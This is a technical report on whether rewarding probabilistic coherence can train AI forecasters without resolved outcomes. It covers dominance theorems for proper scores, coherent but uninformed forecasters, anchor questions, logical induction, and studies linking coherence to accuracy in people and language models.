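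When the rule is an inequality, the improvement can be larger than the squared distance. Predd and colleagues consider forecasts of 0.95 for an event E and 0.55 for an event F that must happen if E does. The nearest coherent forecasts are 0.75 and 0.75, a squared distance of 0.08 away. Moving to them lowers the total score by 0.08 if both events happen or neither does, and by 0.48 if only F happens.

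No other repair can guarantee an improvement larger than the squared distance, |f − g|². When outcomes are weighted by the probabilities in g, moving from f to g improves the average score by exactly |f − g|². Because the Brier score is proper, no other list has a better average than g under this weighting, so no list can improve on f by more than |f − g|² in every outcome. Similarly, nothing dominates a coherent list because it already has the best expected score by its own probabilities.

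### Other scores, other repairs

Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, restate the theorem of Predd and colleagues with the size of the improvement for any proper score. They replace squared distance with the expected extra penalty for forecasting q when the true probability is p. For the logarithmic score this is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

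added up over the questions. Choosing the coherent list that makes this sum smallest improves the logarithmic score by at least that amount in every outcome.

Repairing forecasts of 0.6 and 0.6 again gives 0.5 and 0.5, and improves the logarithmic score by about 0.04. The arbitrage metric of Paleka and colleagues gives the same number for this pair because, as Andrews describes it, the metric is the improvement in performance that an adversary could guarantee. Training a model on the arbitrage metric therefore means training it on the part of its logarithmic score that one can calculate without knowing the outcomes.

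Correcting the same violation improves the two scores by different amounts. If forecasts of a for P and b for not-P have a sum that differs from 1 by v, the guaranteed Brier improvement is v²/2. Hess and Levine show that the logarithmic improvement is approximately v²/[(1 − a + b)(1 + a − b)] for small v. The denominator shrinks toward zero as the pair approaches certainty, which is why the arbitrage metric penalizes violations near 0 and 1 more heavily.

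A repair that cannot worsen one score may still worsen another. The arbitrage metric moved forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 to about 0.966 and 0.034. If P does not happen, that change worsens the total Brier score from 1.77 to 1.87. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses this problem as an objection to the dominance argument for coherence, first raised by Aaron Bronfman. If different reasonable scores recommend different replacements, and each replacement risks a bad result under the other score, an incoherent forecaster might reasonably keep the original forecasts. Anyone training a model can avoid the problem by choosing a score first, but the guarantee then holds only for that score. It does not cover a model trained on the arbitrage metric and evaluated on the Brier score.

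### How much of the error coherence removes

A sure improvement of 0.02 means little until we know how much error there was to remove. Suppose the best available probability of P, given all the evidence on the day of the forecast, is 0.9. Even a forecaster who reports 0.9 and 0.1 has an expected total Brier score of 0.18, because P might not happen. Anything above that is avoidable error, which equals the squared distance from the forecasts to the best available probabilities. For 0.6 and 0.6 it is

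(0.6 − 0.9)² + (0.6 − 0.1)² = 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34.

After the repair it is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. Coherence has removed 0.02 of 0.34, or about 6%.

The projection proof gives the general rule. As Kotawala notes, the inequality holds for the true probabilities as well as for outcomes, provided that the true probabilities are in the coherent set. Writing q for the best available probabilities,

|f − q|² ≥ |f − g|² + |g − q|².

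The left side is the avoidable error before the repair, and |g − q|² is what remains afterwards. When the rule is an equation, such as the negation or AndOr rule, and no repaired forecast runs into 0 or 1, the two sides are equal. The share of avoidable error that the repair removes is then |f − g|²/|f − q|². For P and not-P this becomes

avoidable error = (a + b − 1)²/2 + 2(m − p)²,

where p is the best available probability of P and m = (1 + a − b)/2 is the repaired forecast for it. The first term depends only on the forecasts, and a coherence penalty can measure it. The second depends on p, which nobody can read off the forecasts. In the example the terms are 0.02 and 0.32.

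The same split applies to the pressure that a reward puts on each answer. If training could use the expected Brier score directly, the derivatives would push the forecast for P up with a strength of 0.6 and the forecast for not-P down with a strength of 1.0. The squared-distance penalty pushes both down with a strength of 0.2, which is the part of the accuracy pressure that the two forecasts share. It leaves out an upward push of 0.8 on P and a downward push of 0.8 on not-P, which would move the pair along the coherent set toward 0.9 and 0.1. At 0.5 and 0.5 the coherence pressure is zero, however far those forecasts are from the truth.

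The removable share depends on why the forecasts are wrong. If errors on different questions are independent and equally large on average, the expected removable share is k/n for a set of n questions whose rule amounts to k independent equations. That is a half for P and not-P, a quarter for the four questions in an AndOr set, and a tenth for ten rival candidates. For ten wordings of one question it is nine tenths, because making the answers agree averages out the errors.

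But a forecaster's errors on related questions are rarely independent. A model that underestimates the probability of P because it does not account for some evidence will probably make the same omission on not-P. If it gives 0.6 for P and 0.4 for not-P, the avoidable error is 0.18, but the removable share is zero because the answers already sum to 1. Enforcing coherence is therefore better at removing noise than at correcting mistaken beliefs.

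Since |f − q|² is at least |f − g|², a badly incoherent forecaster must also be inaccurate, and one can calculate a lower bound on the error today. A low penalty does not imply accuracy, and a forecaster can have no penalty at all while knowing nothing about the world. Kotawala warns that one cannot infer anything about calibration from a small distance from coherence, and that repaired forecasts may be confidently wrong.

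The theorem also doesn't help in choosing among coherent forecasts, since none of them dominates another. And some coherent forecasts are worse than some incoherent ones. When the best available probability of P is 0.9, incoherent forecasts of 0.9 for P and 0.2 for not-P have an avoidable error of 0.01, while the coherent pairs 0.5 and 0.5, and 0.1 and 0.9, have avoidable errors of 0.32 and 1.28.

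### A better total can hide a worse answer

The guarantee applies only to the total score of the question set. In the running example, the repair moves the forecast for P from 0.6 to 0.5, further from 0.9, so someone who asked only about P would get a worse answer. The avoidable error on P rises from 0.09 to 0.16, and the total error falls only because the error on not-P drops from 0.25 to 0.16.

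The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a sharper example from Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson. A forecaster knows that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, and gives 0.7 to heads but 0.6 to tails. Every pair of forecasts that dominates this one under the Brier score has a different number for heads, because if heads stays at 0.7, any change to tails worsens the score in one of the two outcomes. Yet the sensible correction is to keep heads at 0.7 and change tails to 0.3, which removes all of the avoidable error. Moving to the nearest coherent pair, 0.55 and 0.45, removes only half. The dominance theorem cannot identify the better correction because it doesn't use what the forecaster knows about the coin.

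Knowing which answer to trust can therefore be worth more in training than the guarantee, which is a reason to hold fixed any answer already trained on outcomes. A trainer with only a rough idea of which answers are reliable can instead give more weight to the questions they answer. With nine times as much weight on P as on not-P, the nearest coherent pair to 0.6 and 0.6 is 0.58 and 0.42, so most of the correction falls on not-P. The weighted total score still improves whether P is true or false, because Predd and colleagues' result allows a different proper score for each question.

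But the trainer has to choose the weights before the outcome is known. Ben Levinstein points out that the importance of a question can depend on what happens. For example, the details of a vaccine rollout matter much more if there is a pandemic. He shows that a score whose weights vary in this way is no longer proper, so the argument from dominance fails.

### Conditional forecasts

If P doesn't happen, a forecast of Q given P has no outcome to compare with, so it has no ordinary Brier score. Conditional questions also make the coherent set non-convex, so the projection proof no longer applies. For the questions P, "Q given P" and "P and Q", the third forecast must equal the product of the first two. The lists (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1) both satisfy this rule, but their midpoint (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) does not, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25.

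*Subjective probability, trivalent logics and compound conditionals* (2023) describes a score that counts the squared error of a conditional forecast only when its condition occurs. The same lists of forecasts are coherent whether coherence is defined by this kind of penalty or by bets. This is also true for every bounded, continuous and strictly proper score, but that class excludes the logarithmic score because its penalty can grow without limit.

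Moving to the nearest coherent forecasts can worsen the score here. Forecasts of 0.5 for all three questions have a total score of 0.75 if P happens, whether or not Q does, and 0.50 if P doesn't happen, since the conditional forecast then isn't scored. The nearest coherent forecasts by ordinary distance are about 0.59, 0.59 and 0.35. If both P and Q happen, their total score is 0.76, slightly worse than the original 0.75.

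The remedy is to multiply the squared change in the conditional forecast by the repaired probability that its condition occurs. Minimizing this weighted distance gives repaired forecasts of about 0.576, 0.634 and 0.365, and the total score falls by more than 0.03 in every outcome. The arbitrage metric does something similar for the logarithmic score by cancelling bets on conditional questions when the condition fails.

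Even with the right distance, the guarantee is weak for forecasts conditional on unlikely events. If P has a probability of 1%, an error of 0.5 in the forecast of Q given P adds only about 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025 to the expected score. Coherence therefore does little to correct forecasts of what would follow from an improbable policy or a rare disaster, which are among the forecasts that most need a substitute for outcomes.

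### Training may not take the shortest route

The guarantee applies to a forecaster that moves to the nearest coherent list, or part of the way there in a straight line. Moving halfway from 0.6 and 0.6, to 0.55 and 0.55, gives 0.015 of the 0.02 improvement. Philosophers have studied such partial repairs because nobody is perfectly coherent. Konek's *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value* summarizes a result of Julia Staffel's that an incoherent person can always move their beliefs toward coherence in some way that is sure to make them more accurate, though not every move toward coherence is sure to do so.

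The penalty is zero for every coherent forecast, so it alone does not determine which one training produces. If a model assigns 0.6 to both P and not-P, only coherent pairs p and 1 − p with p between about 0.49 and 0.51 reduce its error whether P is true or false. The model could remove its whole penalty by lowering P to 0.4 and leaving not-P at 0.6, but if the best available probability of P is 0.9, its avoidable error would rise from 0.34 to 0.50.

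Such a detour can happen without anyone intending it. The penalty pushes equally hard on both forecasts, but training adjusts the model's parameters, and the same adjustment may move one forecast further than the other. If the forecast for P responds three times as strongly, training would lead to 0.45 and 0.55, with an avoidable error of about 0.41. Adjusting the parameters for one question set also changes the model's answers to questions outside it, which the theorem does not cover.

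A model can also become less coherent on the way to becoming more accurate. Suppose it learns something that corrects its forecast for P from 0.6 to 0.9, but its forecast for not-P stays at 0.6 because it does not yet apply the new knowledge there. Its avoidable error falls from 0.34 to 0.25, while its squared distance from coherence rises from 0.02 to 0.125. A coherence penalty would push the new forecast for P back down. *Accuracy and Coherence*, from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, argues that such trade-offs are common in human thinking, and that past a certain point, changes to reasoning that increase its expected accuracy often increase its expected incoherence too.

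A last condition is that the forecasts must not affect the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a mind reader who makes X true if a person gives exactly 0.8 to X and 0.1 to not-X, and who otherwise arranges for the person's forecasts to be inaccurate. A person who gives those forecasts would score worse by becoming coherent. A published forecast that a bank will fail can have a milder effect of this kind if it leads depositors to withdraw their money. Dominance compares two lists of forecasts under the same outcome, so it guarantees nothing when changing the forecasts changes the outcome.

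## Coherent forecasters that know nothing

Removing a forecaster's incoherence moves it into the set of coherent forecasters, all of which have zero penalty. How much a coherence reward can achieve alone therefore depends on how large that set is and which forecasters are in it.

### How much coherence leaves open

Any collection of atoms is an event that someone could ask about. With two logically unrelated questions, P and Q, the event "exactly one of them happens" consists of two of the four atoms, "only P" and "only Q". Four atoms make 2⁴ = 16 events, including the certain one and the impossible one. Three numbers, such as the forecasts for P, Q and "P and Q", determine a coherent forecaster's answers to all 16. In general, k unrelated questions have 2^k atoms and 2^(2^k) events, and 2^k − 1 numbers determine all the coherent forecaster's answers. These numbers can be the probabilities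 of all the atoms but one, since the probabilities of the atoms must sum to 1.

Five questions generate more than four billion events, and a coherent forecaster must derive the probabilities of all of them from the same 31 numbers. But these can be any non-negative numbers that add up to no more than 1. Every such choice has zero penalty on every question set built from the five questions.

Hess and Levine draw the set of coherent forecasts for whether tomorrow will be warm, whether it will be rainy, and whether it will be both. The set is a tetrahedron inside a cube, with a corner for each of the four combinations of warm or not and rainy or not. It fills a sixth of the cube, so three forecasts picked at random would be coherent one time in six. A forecaster at any corner is coherent and certain about everything, but only one corner matches the actual weather.

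### Uninformed forecasters and the ten checks

Suppose the best available probabilities are 60% that P and Q are both true, 30% that only P is true, 5% that only Q is true and 5% that neither is true. The table compares forecasts based on these probabilities with five alternatives. The checks come from Paleka and colleagues and are applied to questions built from logically unrelated events.

| Forecaster | P | Q | P and Q | P or Q | Q given P | Checks failed | Expected Brier score on P |
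|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best available | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.67 | none | 0.09 |
| 50% on everything | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | But, Cond, CondCond | 0.25 |
| Fair coins | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 | none | 0.25 |
| Base rate of 35% | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.35 | none | 0.39 |
| Invented world | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | anything | none | 0.90 |
| Truth exchanged | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.50 | none | 0.73 |

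Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes Negation, Paraphrase and ExpEvidence. It also passes And, Or, AndOr and Consequence. It fails Cond because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. The arbitrage metric penalizes that failure by about 0.07, seven times the threshold. The penalties are larger for CondCond, at about 0.19, and But, at about 0.17. The forecaster fails But because if P and "Q but not P" each had a 50% chance, "P or Q" would have to be certain. A reward that left out these three checks would give this forecaster a perfect score.

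A forecaster can correct that fault without learning anything about the world. It treats each basic question as the toss of a fair coin and gives each compound question a probability equal to the share of atoms in which the answer is yes. This method requires some logic, and its forecasts pass all ten checks.

Real questions are harder to treat this way because they aren't labelled as separate coins. For a crewed Mars landing by 2040 and by 2060, there are three atoms (by 2040, between 2040 and 2060, and not by 2060), so counting atoms gives probabilities of one third and two thirds. Adding a question about 2050 changes these to a quarter and three quarters. A forecaster that answers each question in a separate session needs a rule that doesn't depend on what else is in the set. One such rule treats every first-time event as equally likely to happen in any of the next hundred years. At the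 end of 2026, it gives a Mars landing a 14% chance by the end of 2040 and a 34% chance by the end of 2060. The rule gives the same probabilities for a cure for the common cold, even though they look like sensible forecasts for a Mars landing.

Suppose 35% of the events that people ask about happen. A forecaster can pass every coherence check by giving each event this base rate and treating the events as independent. It will be calibrated, and its average Brier score will be 0.2275, slightly better than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%, although it cannot distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. It does have to recognize when a question is the negation of another and answer 65%. If it answers 35% to both P and not-P, the arbitrage penalty is about 0.09.

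**An invented world.** A carefully plotted novel set in 2060 implies consistent answers to many questions about that year. A forecaster that gives 100% to whatever is true in the novel and 0% to everything else passes all ten checks. Its answers about what would follow from events that don't occur in the novel can take any value, because Cond multiplies them by zero. If the plot is unrelated to what actually happens and half the answers are wrong, the average Brier score is 0.5, twice as bad as always answering 50%.

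Rewarding confidence would exclude the first two forecasters but not this one. Hess and Levine describe a method by Collin Burns and colleagues for reading a language model's beliefs from its internal activity. A simple function of that activity assigns a probability q to a statement and r to its negation, and training minimizes

(q + r − 1)² + min(q, r)².

The second term penalizes indecision. It adds 0.25 when both probabilities are 0.5, and nothing when one is 1 and the other is 0. The penalty is therefore the same whether the forecaster calls a true statement certainly true or certainly false.

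**Exchanged probabilities.** The last forecaster gives each combination of events the probability of the opposite combination. "P and Q" receives the 5% that belongs to "neither", and "only Q" receives the 30% that belongs to "only P". This exchange keeps the forecasts coherent, whereas subtracting every correct forecast from 1 would make "P and Q" (40%) more likely than P (10%), which is impossible. The exchanged forecaster contains as much information as the best one, because anyone who knew about the exchange could undo it, but someone who didn't know would be better off with 50%.

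### Relabelled copies of the truth

The exchange is one case of a general problem, which is that a coherence reward depends only on the forecasts and the logical relations between the questions. Assigning the best available probabilities to the atoms in a different order still gives a probability distribution, so the penalty is still zero. There are 24 possible orders for two questions and 40,320 for three. Averaging over all the orders gives every atom the same probability, as the fair-coin forecaster does.

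This applies to any reward computed only from the forecasts and the logic, including the sure loss and the arbitrage metric, so a more sophisticated penalty of the same kind would not help.

Logical links between the basic questions rule out some of the copies, but not all. Suppose the best forecasts for a Mars landing are 10% by 2040 and 40% by 2060. Swapping yes and no gives 90% and 60%, which fails Consequence. But the atoms can still be reordered. Their best probabilities are 10% for a landing by 2040, 30% for one between 2040 and 2060, and 60% for neither. Reversing the order gives 60%, 30% and 10%, so the forecasts become 60% by 2040 and 90% by 2060, which are coherent but far too optimistic.

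### Which solution training would reach

However, training starts from an existing model, which can determine which of the equally coherent forecasts it reaches. Suppose a pretrained model gives 0.8 to P and 0.5 to not-P. If a squared penalty moves both forecasts equally until they sum to 1, training ends at 0.65 and 0.35. A model that started with the two numbers reversed would end at 0.35 and 0.65, so the starting model determines which side of 50% the final forecast for P falls on.

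*Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* (2025) makes this dependence explicit. It uses "coherence" to mean what this report calls self-agreement, and it looks for the coherent model closest to the current one. It also shows that a more cautious approach based on minimax optimization, which prepares for the worst case, cannot in general produce an improvement.

Paleka and colleagues expect that it is difficult to satisfy a variety of checks without a consistent model of the world. This is perhaps the best argument for the strong version of the proposal. A language model has already learned a lot about the actual world, so answering from that knowledge may be easier than inventing another world or exchanging every event.

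But an easier way to reduce the penalty is to move every forecast toward 50%, which a single adjustment to the model could do for all questions at once. Moving forecasts of 0.8 for P and 0.5 for "not P" halfway toward 50% gives 0.65 and 0.5. The violation of the negation rule falls from 0.3 to 0.15, and its square falls by three quarters, although the forecast for P has become less informative. Conditional checks discourage this shift because it can make coherent forecasts incoherent. For example, coherent forecasts of 0.2 for P, 0.3 for "Q given P" and 0.06 for "P and Q" become 0.35, 0.40 and 0.28, and the arbitrage penalty rises from zero to about 0.03. The mix of checks therefore affects whether training moves forecasts toward 50%, but not whether it favors forecasts that fit the actual world over forecasts that fit an invented one.

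Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why training without outcomes can work at all. Their "coherence" is different again: it measures how well a pretrained model can predict each answer in a set from the others. They add up the logarithms of the model's probabilities,

χ = Σₙ log₂ Pr(answer n | answers 1 to n − 1).

This is the logarithm of the probability of the whole set of answers. Its negative is the number of bits needed to describe the answers to someone who has the model, so the most coherent answers in this sense are those with the shortest description. The proposed explanation for an improvement that seems to come from nowhere is that the supervision was already in the pretrained model.

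This kind of coherence can favour the truth over its exchanged copy, in which every answer is reversed. Suppose a model gives an 80% chance to the correct answer on each of 100 unrelated yes-or-no questions. The correct answers then take about 32 bits to describe and their opposites about 232, so a search for short descriptions would strongly favour the truth. But if the model gives each correct answer only a 20% chance, perhaps because its training text repeats popular mistakes, the wrong answers have the shorter description by the same 200 bits, and the search would favour them instead.

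The most coherent set can also be a poor choice for the individual questions. In an example from Qiu and colleagues, there is a 30% chance that someone uses mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and four other combinations have a 17.5% chance each. The most coherent answer is mayonnaise for both. But mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries each have a 35% chance overall, so a forecaster scored on each food separately should choose those instead.

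Qiu and colleagues also prove a guarantee about accuracy, meaning here the share of correct answers, but it needs some labelled questions. If a set of answers takes D bits to describe, its overall accuracy differs from its accuracy on N labelled questions by at most

√[(2D + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N],

with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 labelled questions and δ = 5%, the limit is 32 percentage points for a 100-bit description and 15 points for a 20-bit one. Simplicity therefore helps, but with no labels there is no guarantee. The theorem also assumes that the labelled questions are a random sample of all the questions. Questions that resolve this year are not a random sample of questions about 2060.

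### What anchor questions add

The weaker version of the proposal relies on anchor questions, whose probabilities come from outcomes or other outside evidence. Anchors remove many of the bad solutions. For example, if outcome training has fixed the probability of P at 90%, a forecaster that swaps the probabilities of P and not-P is now penalized.

How much anchors reveal about a distant question depends on the logical connection. Consider three questions about a new reactor design that cannot operate without a licence:

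- S: it delivers power by the end of 2028.
- L: it delivers power by the end of 2045, under a licence granted by the end of 2028.
- M: it receives a licence by the end of 2028.

S implies L, and L implies M. If outcome training has fixed S at 10% and M at 60%, any forecast for L from 10% to 60% is coherent. The penalty pushes a forecast of 75% for L down to 60% and a forecast of 5% up to 10%. It has no effect on forecasts within that range.

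Suppose the best available probability of L is 15%. Then there is a 5% chance that the reactor starts between 2029 and 2045, and a 45% chance that it receives the licence but does not deliver power by 2045. Swapping these two probabilities raises L to 55% and leaves both anchors unchanged. Forecasts of 15% and 55% for L earn the same reward, although the second has an avoidable error of 0.16. A forecast of 35%, the middle of the range, could never be more than 25 points from the best probability, but the coherence reward does not favour it either.

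A result by Hess and Levine shows when anchors determine another probability exactly. Each event can be written as a list of four numbers, with 1 for each atom in which it occurs and 0 for the others. The atoms, in order, are that S happens, L happens without S, M happens without L, and M does not happen. S is then (1, 0, 0, 0), M is (1, 1, 1, 0), and the certain event is (1, 1, 1, 1). The anchors determine an event's probability if its list is a sum of constant multiples of these three lists. If every atom has a positive probability, they determine it only if this condition holds. The second and third entries are equal in all three lists, so no combination can produce L, which is (1, 1, 0, 0).

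One more forecast would be enough to determine L's probability. If L has a 25% chance given M, its probability must be 0.25 × 0.60 = 15%. But even after the licence is granted, the answer to that conditional question may not be known until 2045. The penalty can combine a near-term forecast with a long-range one, but someone still has to supply the long-range one.

The same thing happens with more anchors. Suppose a forecaster has learned from outcomes the probability of every combination of answers to five near-term questions, which takes 31 numbers. A logically unrelated question about 2060 adds 32 free numbers, one for the probability of the distant event in each near-term scenario. Coherence with the anchors determines none of them. Training on the near-term questions may still improve the distant forecasts, because the same parameters produce both, but this would be due to generalization,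 not the penalty.

### When resisting exploitation does produce accuracy

In one mathematical setting, a forecaster that nobody can exploit does become accurate. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) studies a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements while a slow process proves new theorems. As with Dutch books, each probability is a price, here for a share that pays $1 if the statement is true.

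Traders can return every day. A trader exploits the reasoner if the trader's possible losses stay within some limit while the possible gains grow without limit. The possible gains and losses are those under every assignment of true and false that the theorems proved so far have not ruled out. A logical inductor is a reasoner that no trader can exploit with an efficient strategy, meaning one whose computing time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can be a logical inductor.

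Their simplest example shows how this differs from a coherence penalty. A reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. Once the proof appears, every share is worth a dollar, so the trader's total profit grows by 50 cents a day without limit. The reasoner can avoid this only by raising the price. A forecaster that treats questions as fair coins would lose money in the same way, although it passes every coherence check on questions that remain open.

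This pressure can make beliefs accurate well before the proofs arrive. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but takes longer and longer to run, and let statement n be the claim that its output on input n is one of those three numbers. If the price of statement n on day n kept falling below 95 cents, a trader could buy a share, wait for the proof, make at least 5 cents in profit and repeat the trade. The price must therefore approach $1, even if the proof of statement n arrives long after day n. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying enough earlier ones.

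Traders can also profit from statements that never pay out. Suppose "A or B" is provable but neither A nor B is. A trader who buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents spends $5 on shares that must be worth at least $10. This is an ordinary Dutch book, and it forces the prices to become coherent without revealing which of A and B is true. Similarly, if a long series of groups each contains seven statements, exactly three of them true, a logical inductor learns to make the seven probabilities add up to about 3, even while it can't tell which three are true. If a statement can never be proved or refuted, its probability settles between 0 and 1, coherent with the others, and no payout ever corrects it.

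Accuracy thus depends on timely feedback. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's forecasts for a series of statements become unbiased on average if the answers to earlier statements can be worked out before the next forecast is due. A forecaster answering thousands of questions about 2060 today gets no such feedback, because none of the questions will resolve before it has answered them all.

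Even with feedback, the guarantee holds only in the long run. A logical inductor would still satisfy the definition if you set all its probabilities to zero on day 23. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", partly because there is no useful bound on how long it may take to become accurate.

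## Whether more coherent forecasters are more accurate

A forecaster can be perfectly coherent without any knowledge of the subject, but such forecasters may be rare. If coherent answers usually come from knowledge of the subject, in both people and models, coherence will correlate with accuracy in practice. Psychologists have been looking for this correlation in people since the 1980s. The evidence from language models is newer and comes from a few small comparisons.

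### Coherence and skill in people

Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, write that most earlier studies found only weak connections between coherence and accuracy. Collins, Mandel and colleagues, in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, think the early studies had little chance of finding a stronger connection because they had too few participants and scored coherence and accuracy differently. The accuracy score squared each error, so errors in opposite directions added up, while the coherence score averaged the errors, so they cancelled. Someone whose probabilities summed to 120% on one question and 80% on the next would have counted as coherent.

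Mellers and colleagues tested superforecasters, the most accurate 2% of participants in each year of a large geopolitical forecasting tournament. Their first survey compared 173 superforecasters with 75 regular forecasters and 92 undergraduates, and their second compared 67 superforecasters with 90 regular forecasters and 186 undergraduates. Superforecasters matched or beat the other groups on the coherence tasks, which were reasoning problems such as working out the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has breast cancer. But the regular forecasters had no training in probabilistic reasoning and had worked alone, while the superforecasters had worked in elite teams, so experience may explain part of the difference.

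Ho and Budescu (2020) developed a questionnaire that tests how well people apply the rules of probability, and gave it to 243 users of the website Good Judgment Open. Questionnaire scores correlated at −0.41 with Brier scores, meaning that people who reasoned more coherently tended to be more accurate. Tests of numeracy and of resistance to tempting wrong answers had weaker correlations. Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein (2025), in *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters*, found the same relation in three tournaments that rewarded accuracy, and questionnaire scores explained accuracy better than measures of any other personal trait they tested.

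A correlation of 0.41 accounts for about 17% of the variation in accuracy, which is a lot for a short test. But the questionnaire measures whether people understand the rules, not whether their forecasts obey them, so it is closer to an ability test than to a coherence penalty.

### Giving coherent people more weight

If coherence is a sign of knowledge, giving more weight to a group's more coherent members should improve its average forecast. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) weights each person by e^(−5d), where d is the straight-line distance from the person's answers to the nearest coherent ones. Someone who answers 50% to each of four rival hypotheses has a distance of 0.5 and gets about 8% of the weight of a perfectly coherent person.

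Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, tested this kind of weighting on 58 psychology students. For each of 60 topics, the students judged how likely four statements were to be true, for example that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that he was not, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one or the other of them was. Collins and colleagues reanalysed the answers, first correcting everyone's incoherence so that any further gain had to come from the weighting. Weighting reduced the average absolute error by up to 21.4% compared with counting everyone equally. This was the best result among many combinations of group size and formula, so a typical gain would be smaller.

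About half of the students judged the four statements on a topic one after another. The rest saw all the other topics before returning to the same one. Weighting by coherence worked better in the second group, where coherence was harder to achieve. Collins and colleagues explain that a student who knows Armstrong was first on the moon will give coherent answers without trying, while one who is guessing can make neighbouring answers fit together but is unlikely to remember a number from 60 questions ago.

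Students' coherence on a topic, such as the moon landing, was a sign of how much they knew about that topic but a poor sign of how much they knew about others. When Collins and colleagues weighted students on each topic by their coherence on the other 59, the gains were small and uneven.

This effect may be weaker for forecasts. The students who knew an answer were certain of it, and answers of 0% and 100% are easy to keep coherent. An expert on a close election has to choose a number around 55%, and may choose a different one an hour later.

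Collins and colleagues found a larger gain, up to 38.0%, in data from 2,858 people who answered questions about two species of turtle. But these participants were given some of the probabilities and had to calculate the rest, so the right answers followed from the laws of probability, and coherence was almost the same thing as accuracy. Even there, four participants answered 50% to every question, which happened to be coherent, so the formula gave them a high weight. Larger groups were more likely to include one of these participants and become less accurate.

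Mandel and colleagues asked 50 British intelligence analysts to judge which of four tribes a detained person belonged to. An average that gave more weight to the more coherent analysts was slightly less accurate than a plain average. The researchers suggest that weighting didn't help because every analyst had all the relevant information, and because correcting each analyst's incoherence had already produced most of the possible gain.

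The results for real forecasts are more favourable. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2011) used nearly half a million estimates that about 16,000 people made for the 2008 US presidential election. Weighting people by measures of their credibility made the combined forecasts significantly more accurate. Mellers and colleagues cite studies in which coherence weighting produced gains of more than 30% over a simple average.

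### Correlations across eight language models

Paleka and colleagues compared coherence with accuracy for forecasters based on eight language models, from Llama 3.1 8B to o1-preview, with and without an instruction to reason step by step. They used 242 questions from forecasting sites and 1,000 generated from news articles, all of which resolved between May and August 2024, after the models' training text ended. Each forecaster also answered 500 question sets for each of the ten coherence checks, except o1-preview, which answered 50 per check because of its cost.

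The table shows the correlation between average penalty and average Brier score. Lower is better for both, so a positive correlation means the more coherent forecasters were more accurate. The second column shows whether a forecaster that always answers 50% passes the check.

| Check | Always 50% | Site questions, arbitrage | Site questions, frequentist | News questions, arbitrage | News questions, frequentist |
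|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cond | fails | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| CondCond | fails | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| But | fails | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| And | passes | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Negation | passes | 0.60 | 0.67 | −0.36 | −0.13 |
| Paraphrase | passes | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Consequence | passes | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| ExpEvidence | passes | 0.20 | 0.77 | −0.11 | 0.06 |
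| AndOr | passes | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Or | passes | 0.14 | 0.24 | −0.24 | −0.31 |
| All ten together | fails | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

Paleka and colleagues left out forecasters with a Brier score worse than 0.25, such as Llama 3.1 8B in its basic setup. Including them would probably have raised the correlations, because weak models tend to be both incoherent and inaccurate. But the exclusion also limits the result to models that already know something about the actual world. A forecaster that gave coherent answers about an invented world would probably score worse than 0.25 and be excluded.

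They also compared the Brier scores with error rates on the college-level part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. The correlations were 0.55 for the site questions and 0.38 for the news questions. The combined coherence scores correlated more strongly with the Brier scores on both collections, but the smaller differences, such as 0.49 against 0.38, could easily be chance. Even with fifteen independent forecasters, an observed correlation of 0.49 would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about zero to 0.8, and these forecasters weren't independent, since several shared a model.

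Stronger models are better at most things, so even a test with no forecasting questions can predict forecasting accuracy. Paleka and colleagues accept that this explains part of their result, and their correlations don't show whether coherence would still predict accuracy among models of equal general ability. They also cite a study by Raj and colleagues that found little or no correlation between giving the same answer to reworded questions and giving true answers on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

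### Checks that always answering 50% would fail

The checks that correlate most strongly with accuracy are mostly the ones that a constant 50% forecast fails. It fails Cond, CondCond and the But check, whose average correlation is between 0.63 and 0.75 in every column of the table. For the other seven checks, the averages are 0.41 and 0.54 on the site questions, and only 0.03 and 0.13 on the news questions. This grouping was chosen after the results were known and compares only three checks with seven, so it is suggestive at best. The And check is a clear exception, since a constant 50% passes it and its correlations are all above 0.5.

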